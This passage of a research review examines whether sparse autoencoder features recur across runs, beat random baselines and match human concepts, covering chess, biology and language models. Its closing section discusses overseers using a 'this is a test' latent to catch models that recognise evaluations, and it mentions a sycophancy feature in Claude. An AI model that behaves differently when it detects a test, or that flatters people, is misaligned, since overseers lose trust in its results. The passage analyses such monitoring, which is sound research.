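On this evidence, sparsity mostly exposes a match that already exists rather than creating one. Fitting the same sparse code to people and to VGG-16 did not make their dimensions match, since the network's "animal" dimension includes cages. Training has a clearer effect on the match. Mahner, Lam and colleagues examined nine models that had received extra training on human similarity judgements, and eight had more recurring dimensions than before. The training also improved predictions of human choices and macaque brain activity.

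However, these experiments all fitted sparse codes to models that were already trained, rather than enforcing sparsity during training, so they can't rule out that sparse training would bring a network's concepts closer to ours. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical networks, one with sparse activity and one without, and giving both the odd-one-out task.

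## Whether sparse features recur across runs and beat chance

If sparsity pushes learners towards one particular set of concepts, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activity from the same model should find the same latents, even if they start from different random weights. A trained dictionary should also do clearly better than a dictionary of random directions. Neither test involves people, so passing both wouldn't show that a latent matches a human concept. But a latent is weak evidence that the model has the concept on its label if it doesn't reappear in another run, or if the label would fit a random direction just as well.

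### Matching features between dictionaries

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 30,000 in another. Researchers usually compare latents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones, and typically about 0.04 for two random directions in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers then either match each latent to the most similar one in the other dictionary or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

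Two features usually count as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are very unlikely to be that close, but matching features can still differ substantially. In the earlier table of a mouse, an elephant, a marble and a truck, the axes of the two systems are 45 degrees apart, so they would count as matching even though one unit separates animals from other things and the matching unit in the other system separates elephants from marbles.

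Two dictionaries could also share directions but activate them on different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore measures agreement between directions separately from agreement between codes.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M, a small language model, had about 32,000 latents each and shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders for Pythia, about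 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to short fragments inside longer words. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

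The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than top-k ones, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents recurred in smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

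They attribute the differences between runs to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, which describe the best dictionary rather than the one training reaches. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found a large gap between the best dictionary and the trained ones. He trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features, some of which occurred only alongside others. No run recovered the full dictionary, and none merged the nested features, although merging them is known to be optimal in the two-feature case. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes had about ten times as many active latents as the true codes. Some results about optimal dictionaries, whether optimistic or pessimistic, may therefore not describe trained ones.

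### Stable and unstable features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. The average was about 75% of those runs. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

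They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compare their importance, the team switched off some stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Switching off the unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, while switching off the stable ones did much more damage.

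Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Unstable latents mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, so less is lost than their number suggests.

The unstable latents aren't just noise, because as a group they occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones and much the same region of the space in every run. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The highest cosine between the two sets is 0.67, so no directions match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

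This is the rotation problem again, confined to part of the space, where sparsity apparently doesn't single out one set of axes as it should. Gerasimov and colleagues got the same result with artificial data. When they packed known features into a few dimensions, the autoencoders found the right region in every run but not the individual features.

One remedy is to pool the latents from several runs and keep the ones that recur most. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way, and after brief further training these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

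Another way to make features recur more often across runs is to penalise large weights as well as activity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) did this with top-k autoencoders for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed all but roughly 1,700 of the 16,384 latents, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that a smaller dictionary without the penalty might learn similar features.

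### Changing the dictionary size and the data

Peng and colleagues ran three tests of their recovery principle, which predicts that sparse dictionaries recover the most common features first. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B.

The first test checked whether the latents of a small dictionary reappear in larger ones. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

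The second test used dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets built from other sources. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across collections, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components. So similarity between the collections can't explain all of the agreement. But principal components are a fairly weak baseline, because components with nearly equal variances can rotate a lot after a small change in the data.

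The third test concerned hierarchies, such as words that begin with "a" and the subsets that begin with "ab" or "ap". Critics have shown that a parent feature often breaks up as a dictionary grows, and the theory predicts that the parent will eventually return. The table gives the share of words in each group that activated the best "a" latent.

| Dictionary size | Words starting with "ab" | Words starting with "ap" |
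|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% |

The largest dictionary also had separate latents for "ab" and "ap". For letters, places and species, detection at every level of the hierarchy was best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes.

However, the team had also allowed more latents to be active in the larger dictionaries, with 128 per text in the largest and 32 in the smallest. When they gave the small dictionaries the same allowance, the dip disappeared. Too strict a limit on activity therefore seems to have broken up the parent, which supports both the critics' diagnosis and the optimists' reply that better settings can avoid the damage.

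### Why the figures differ so much

The table shows these results alongside those of Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook. "Both" means that the encoder and the decoder had to match.

| Model | What changed | Latents | Match required | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Seed | 131,072 | Both | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | Seed | 32,768 | Both | 42% |
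| Pythia-70M | Seed | 16,384 | Both | Under 2% |
| GPT-2 | Seed | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Embedding models | Dictionary size | 4,096 | Decoder | 69–73% |
| Embedding models | Training text | 16,384 | Decoder | 26–59% |

These figures are compatible, partly because they are percentages of very different totals. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, while 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000. A small dictionary has room only for common features, which tend to recur, while a large one also includes many rare features that often don't. So the percentage can fall while the number of recurring features rises, as the recovery principle predicts.

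The matching rule matters just as much. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48% of latents had a partner with a similar decoder direction, but under 2% passed a stricter test that also compares encoders. The studies also differ in training length and in how many latents could be active. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, while the other studies used activity recorded token by token inside language models. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on language models.

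These results are consistent with a dictionary that has a core of common features, which most runs find, and many other features that vary from run to run. They don't support a single figure for how reproducible sparse features are.

### Agreement between models

Different models also share some features. Peng and colleagues compared when latents were active in their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents, or 8%, had a match in the other dictionary with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one at 0.5 or above. The shared features included ones for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities.

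*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for shared features more directly, by training one sparse code for several models at once. A code computed from one model's activity has to reconstruct the activity of the others too. The experiment used three vision models with different training goals (DinoV2, SigLIP and an image classifier). More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents were active about equally often in all three, but each model could activate the same latent on different images. A stricter measure counts how often all three activate a latent on the same part of the same image. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened 50–80% of the time.

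Joint training rewards shared latents, so some of this agreement comes from the method. Only 23–38% of the shared latents had a counterpart in a dictionary trained on a single model, even at a looser threshold of 0.5. Some latents were active only in DinoV2, including ones for lines converging towards a vanishing point. People have that concept too, so a concept people recognize can still be uncommon among models.

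In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) give the clearest evidence that a sparse description brings models closer together. They were studying the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models become more alike as they improve because they approach the same picture of the world. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each set of representations from 24 models that process images, text or both. For each captioned photograph, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to each model and counted how many neighbours each pair of models shared.

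The overlap was usually higher for the sparse codes than for the dense activity they came from, especially when one model processed images and the other text. The few exceptions were small and mostly involved two models of the same kind. Because these autoencoders were not trained to agree, the overlap is better evidence of convergence than joint training can give. But the team also removed latents that were active on more than 10% of inputs or on almost none, which may account for part of the improvement.

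Nearest neighbours measure a geometric match, which is possible without matching units, so Bangachev and colleagues also paired the latents of different models one to one. The pairs' total similarity exceeded that of shuffled data by thousands of standard deviations. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but the result doesn't show that individual latents match closely. With so much data, even a weak correlation would be many standard deviations from zero.

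Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that models may share the arrangement of their features more than the features themselves. They paired latents from different language models by how similarly they activated, then compared the arrangement of the paired directions using measures that ignore rotation. The arrangements were similar in the middle layers of several pairs of models. Similarity scores rose significantly after they removed pairs that responded to punctuation or line breaks, so the result applies to a selected part of each dictionary.

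### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found real features. They first created artificial 100-dimensional activity from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs on this activity, each with the correct dictionary size and L0.

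When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, though they still explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues think top-k's strict limit on how many features can be active for each input makes training less likely to find alternative solutions.

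This is a hard test. By the compressed sensing formula given earlier, recovering $K$ active features out of $N$ requires more than a constant times $K\ln(N/K)$ dimensions. Here $K\ln(N/K)$ is about 102, and the data had 100 dimensions. For the autoencoders the team trained on Gemma 2 2B, it is about 980, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. The artificial task may therefore be harder than the real one, although the top-k design's success shows that the features could be learned in at least one version.

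The second experiment used real activity from language models, where nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random ones.

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
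- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for one design on Gemma 2 2B. To measure concept detection, the team used a single latent to classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language; guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, they changed latents to alter one fact about a subject while leaving others alone.

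| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept detection | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 for interpretability, close to the fully trained version's 0.90. To get this score, one language model describes a latent from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. The top-k design had no special advantage on real activity, where its partly random versions were also competitive.

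The soft-frozen dictionary isn't fully random, because it can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a learned direction, compared with about 0.02 by chance. Raising the minimum cosine to the starting value to 0.95 lowers that maximum to about 0.31, but the editing score then fell only to 0.68, so this freedom to learn doesn't explain the whole result.

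The interpretability test is also based only on when a latent is active. That depends on the encoder, which the soft-frozen version trains freely. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that latents can be readable even when their directions stay close to random, but not that random activity is just as readable.

Some of the features' readability may come from the text itself. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in language models that had learned nothing because their weights were random.

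Korznikov and colleagues also found that after 5% of training, most dictionary directions had barely moved, although the autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Two dictionaries that start from the same seed may therefore look alike because neither has moved far, so their agreement isn't good evidence of shared features. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection, and they think an earlier study's success in matching features between layers probably depended on that shared seed.

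Trained dictionaries usually beat the partly random ones. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons by Korznikov and colleagues, and did significantly better at concept detection and editing in about two-thirds of them. The team presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

Later work has used similar controls. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, at every level of sparsity, trained autoencoders reconstructed vectors describing places on Earth better than a frozen decoder did. But choosing the best 16 of 1,024 random directions for each place explained 78% of the variance in one dataset, compared with 70% for the first 16 principal components. Much of a sparse code's accuracy can therefore come from having many directions to choose from. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks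 Reliable?* (2026) adds the opposite control, a perfect autoencoder built from the known features of artificial data. A useful benchmark should give it a much higher score than the random versions.

### What an interpretability score leaves out

A high interpretability score means that a description predicts when a latent is active on the test passages. It doesn't mean that the latent would appear in another run. When Jedryszek and Crook added their weight penalty, the share of recurring latents rose more than tenfold, while the average interpretability score hardly changed. A high score also doesn't mean that the latent's direction matches one the model uses, since nearly random directions score almost as well.

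It can also miss cases where a latent should be active but isn't. Half of the test passages are chosen because they activate the latent, and the description is based on such passages too. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore measured sensitivity, the probability that a latent is active on new text similar to the text that activates it. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the latent. They didn't use a written description, so a bad one couldn't affect the result.

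One study examined a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages meant to resemble their original examples, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check the resemblance, people compared some of the passages that had failed to activate a latent with its original examples. They judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the latent.

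Only about 6% of these latents therefore had poor sensitivity. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the sample, either because the latents were rare or because they often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Passing the test is also easier than matching a human concept. A latent that is active only for requests to make explosives could score perfectly on passages about explosives, even if its label were "harmful requests".

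Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. To find out why, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents in top-k autoencoders for GPT-2 stayed active when the text was paraphrased. Common latents nearly always did. Rare ones stayed active 65% of the time when 32 latents could be active at once, but only 50% when 128 could. Changing only the dictionary size made a difference of about two percentage points.

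The cause seems to be the cutoff between the latents that stay active and those the autoencoder sets to zero. When many latents score close to the cutoff, a small change in wording can reorder them. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Some of the decline may be less serious than it looks, because a higher limit also admits weakly active latents that a lower one would exclude.

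This complicates the advice to allow more active latents. A higher limit can help a general latent such as "dog" stay active alongside "Labrador", but it can also make rare latents less reliable when the text is reworded. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the autoencoder to keep active latents ranked above their closest competitors after a paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by about nine percentage points, with little effect on reconstruction.

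## Machine concepts that people lack

A feature can recur in every run, beat every random baseline and still match no concept people have. Language models are a poor place to look for such features, because they learn from text people wrote. Chess programs are a better place, because players have recorded their ideas for centuries and the best programs are far stronger than any person.

### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

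DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero starts with a random neural network and learns only by playing against itself. For each position, the network gives every move a probability and predicts the result of the game. A search uses these outputs to explore continuations, and training moves the network's outputs towards what the search finds.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network represents human chess concepts. They treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to each position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some of the rules, including those for king safety and piece mobility, came from the chess engine Stockfish, and the team wrote another 116.

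For each concept, they trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. An L1 penalty on the weights favoured probes that used few neurons. The probes mostly did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network. Their accuracy rose quickly after about 32,000 training steps. Across the network's 20 blocks, accuracy typically increased until about halfway through, then levelled off. The network had therefore learned to compute something that makes these concepts easy to read from its activations.

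AlphaZero's evaluations also came to resemble human ones. When the team predicted them from the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the relative piece values approached the ones people use. Total piece value mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later.

Human text can't explain this match, because AlphaZero saw no human games and no part of its objective favoured human-like activity. The sparsity penalty applied only to the probes, so the result supports the view that the task itself can produce human concepts. But people and AlphaZero play the same game by the same rules, which is far more than most pairs of learners share. A successful probe also doesn't show that any single neuron matches the concept, or that the network uses it.

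AlphaZero's concepts also match human concepts only partly. Its agreement with Stockfish's measure of threats rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activity into non-negative factors, and most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a sharper decline in a different program, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six human concepts were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15, where guessing would give 50%. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. However, the decline shows only that the probes could no longer reliably detect the human concepts. The later layers may hold unfamiliar concepts, or they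 may have dropped information that the model no longer needed to choose a move.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Accuracy for "knight outposts" (secure advanced squares for a knight) fell from 84% to 72%, and accuracy for the other five concepts fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. The directions that seemed to represent these concepts therefore partly tracked familiar arrangements of pieces, and matched the human concepts less closely than the results on ordinary positions suggested.

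### Searching for new chess concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to look for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with the irrelevant parts removed, and represent it as a direction in the network's activity.

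1. **Choose positions.** They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. **Find a sparse vector.** For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some weaker ones. The team looked for the vector $v$ with the smallest L1 norm that scores the preferred line at least as high as a weaker one at every step.
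3. **Test whether it is teachable.** They found other positions where the same vector favours the preferred line, and called these prototypes. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest.
4. **Test whether it is new.** They kept a vector only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the main directions of activity in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

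The condition in the second step is

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \geq v^\top z_t^- \ \text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activity on the preferred and weaker lines. The inequality reverses for plans that work by avoiding something. If the preferred lines consistently raise one neuron's activity but raise another's only half the time, the penalty favours a vector that leaves out the second neuron.

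This kind of sparsity limits how many neurons a concept involves, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many concepts can be active at a position.

The third step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth eliminated 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both. Schut and colleagues expected many candidates to be known concepts or patterns that apply to only one position, so the eliminated ones weren't necessarily beyond human understanding.

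The control for the teaching test was to train the same student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The network learned much less from these than from the prototypes. But the prototypes also helped it more when it was tested on random positions, so some of their benefit must be general.

The novelty test compares games, which are an incomplete record of what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it, or may know it and consider it unsound. The test also has no minimum margin, so a vector can pass even if AlphaZero's games describe it only slightly better than human games do. In one of the two layers the team used, activity from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for human games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but the difference is only about 5%.

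### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of the concepts to four leading grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. The team assigned each player a different set of three or four concepts, without naming or explaining them. The players first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

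| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for this spread of gains and losses. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

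The bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, although the student network did. The players may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. Teaching a player one concept and testing them on another would help separate the two explanations. Answers were also marked correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. The team presents the study as a proof of concept.

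One concept illustrates what the players had to learn. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero reaches the same square by a detour that provokes Black into advancing a pawn, which weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. This leaves White better if the pawn has moved, but losing if it hasn't. In the second puzzle, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural", and solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two afterwards.

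Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals. They admit that exactly what the two puzzles have in common may not be clear. The concept is one of the alien features that the first section described as unfamiliar but learnable, and it may also be one of those too complex for a short description. If the grandmasters did learn it, they learned it from examples.

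A sparse feature can therefore represent a concept that people lack but can learn. Sparsity may have helped people learn the new concept, but it didn't make that concept match one they already had. We don't know how much it helped, because the team didn't try the same search without the L1 penalty, and most of the selection came from the teaching test. Lomasov and colleagues provide a little evidence that sparsity matters. Their version of the sparse vectors detected all six human concepts 4 to 7 percentage points more accurately than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, but the two methods also had different training objectives.

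The selection also means these 13 concepts were probably easier to teach than most. The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge people could learn.

### Sparse features in biology models

Biology is another place to look, because models can learn from proteins and genomes, and databases record many of the patterns biologists already know. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two layers of Boltz-2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and how strongly they bind to small molecules called ligands. They then compared the latents with annotations in the protein database UniProt.

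Scoring each position in a protein separately gave a matching latent for 29% of the annotated concepts in the better layer. Counting missed cases by whole complex (a protein with its ligand) raised this to 53%. One latent matched the active sites of proteases, enzymes that cut other proteins, with an F1 score of 0.93. But a score of 0.5 counted as a match, and a latent can reach that by activating on every case of a concept even if two-thirds of its activations are wrong.

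For comparison, neurons in the protein language model ESM-2 matched only 0.8% of the concepts by position and 20% by complex. These figures don't isolate the effect of sparsity, because ESM-2 is a different model from Boltz-2.

These percentages measure how many of the known concepts have a latent, not how many of the 16,384 latents correspond to something known, so we can't use them to determine how many latents are alien.

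To find out what some of the others do, Migliorini and colleagues used the latents to predict Boltz-2's own estimates of binding strength, and 291 of them explained about 53% of the variation. Most of the ten most influential latents in each layer were active on ligands, which have few annotations, so the team couldn't match them to specific concepts. A chemist might recognise some of them, so a latent without a match may represent something new, something familiar that nobody has annotated, or nothing coherent.

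A latent that seems to match no human concept may be a mixture of several. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProtSAE* that latents in ordinary autoencoders for protein models often combine several biological concepts. Their design reserves some latents for annotated concepts and leaves the rest for unknown ones. During training, the autoencoder tended to rely on the unreserved latents, so they added a rule that forces a reserved latent to contribute when its concept seems to be present. At least in this case, the training objective didn't favour the biologists' concepts over mixtures. The reserved latents do match the annotations, but this isn't evidence of natural convergence because they were trained to match.

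Researchers can rule out some artefacts by checking whether a latent recurs across runs and beats random baselines. They can then test whether it predicts something in new data. Migliorini and colleagues tested their binding predictions on a separate set of complexes, but the target was still Boltz-2's estimate. Success on this test shows that the latents carry information related to the model's output, but laboratory measurements would be needed to show that they track real chemistry. The same applies to sparse features from genome models such as Evo 2, where a recurring pattern may reflect biology or how people collected the sequences.

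### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They use this distinction to explain why some studies of sparse autoencoders have been encouraging and others disappointing. Three of the five researchers also proposed the theory of atomic features.

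The studies with disappointing results started with known concepts. In one, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used latents did no better than ones that used the model's activity directly. In another, which tested 500 concepts, simpler methods were better than latents at detecting a concept in text, and prompting or further training was better at making a model write about it. Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activity. If you already know what to look for and have labelled examples, you may as well use the original activity.

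Discovery starts with a question, such as which concepts make people click on a news headline. The researchers turn the headlines into vectors, train a sparse autoencoder on them and select the latents that best predict clicks. A language model then describes what activates each latent. This method produced more hypotheses that passed statistical tests than either selecting directly from the vectors' own dimensions or asking a language model for ideas, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The advantage over the vectors' own dimensions suggests that the sparse code itself helps.

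Another example is how a language model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model wrote the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes in advance, and researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model's activity.

The distortions described earlier matter less for this kind of work. Suppose a latent for "dog" predicts clicks on headlines but misses Labradors. A researcher can use it to form the hypothesis that mentioning a dog predicts clicks, then test that hypothesis without the latent by labeling every headline that mentions a dog, including those about Labradors. A detector that relied on the latent would keep missing Labradors.

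However, researchers can only discover concepts that the dictionary contains, and sparse dictionaries are often incomplete. A list of readable neurons might also work for discovery. Peng and colleagues note more encouraging recent results with known concepts, so sparse dictionaries aren't strictly limited to discovering unknown ones.

They also use "unknown" in a weaker sense than the AlphaZero study does. They mean that the researcher doesn't know in advance which concept will answer the question. The concept itself may be familiar, such as surprise, which might turn out to predict clicks. The headline method would probably miss a concept like AlphaZero's because it depends on describing each latent in words, whereas the grandmasters could learn from examples that nobody could describe precisely.

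### Features that are not concepts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers doubts that every interpretable feature is a concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature may reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour, although the model could also have an explicit goal of flattering people.

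Chalmers suggests that other features may correspond to whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or to attitudes, such as uncertainty. Some may carry information that is useful to the network but hard to interpret. He also warns that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to know what a system represents. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

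Shared and alien concepts are hard to count because a latent that matches no human concept may be an intermediate step in a calculation, and a latent's familiar label may describe the model's behaviour rather than anything the model represents.

The same question applies to the AlphaZero vectors. The method selects vectors that score preferred lines of play above weaker ones, so they could represent a tendency to choose a certain kind of plan rather than a concept of that plan. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, a definition that covers both. To tell them apart, researchers could check whether a vector also responds when AlphaZero's opponent carries out the same kind of plan, as we would expect if it represented the concept.

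## How close a match human oversight needs

How closely a latent has to match a human concept depends on what the overseer wants to do with the latent. An overseer may be able to work with an imperfect match, much as a doctor can use a blood test that reacts to some harmless conditions, as long as it catches the disease and a second test can settle doubtful cases.

### What an overseer needs from a concept

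Suppose an overseer uses the latent labelled "this is a test" to decide which of a model's good results to trust. The latent has to be active whenever the model recognises one of the overseer's tests. This requires a match in use, but the latent can also be active in some other cases, because a false alarm only wastes some of the overseer's time, while a miss may lead them to trust the wrong model. The overseer can also use several latents together. On bird photographs, Klotz and colleagues found that groups of latents captured the marked attributes better than single latents did.

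Misses do more harm when they are systematic. A latent that misses a random tenth of tests will miss three independent tests in a row only about once in 1,000 times. But if a more specific latent has absorbed all the tests about computer security, the general latent will miss every one, however many the overseer runs.

The latent and the human concept also have to match in use on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. Suppose the two disagree on one input in 1,000 during ordinary use. If a new deployment makes those inputs 100 times as common, they will disagree on one input in ten. Features that always occur together, such as tests and exam-like formatting in the earlier example, are one source of such errors. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them. Sparse directions can sometimes give a warning, though.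 *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses them to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones and to find where a model has started to rely on spurious features.

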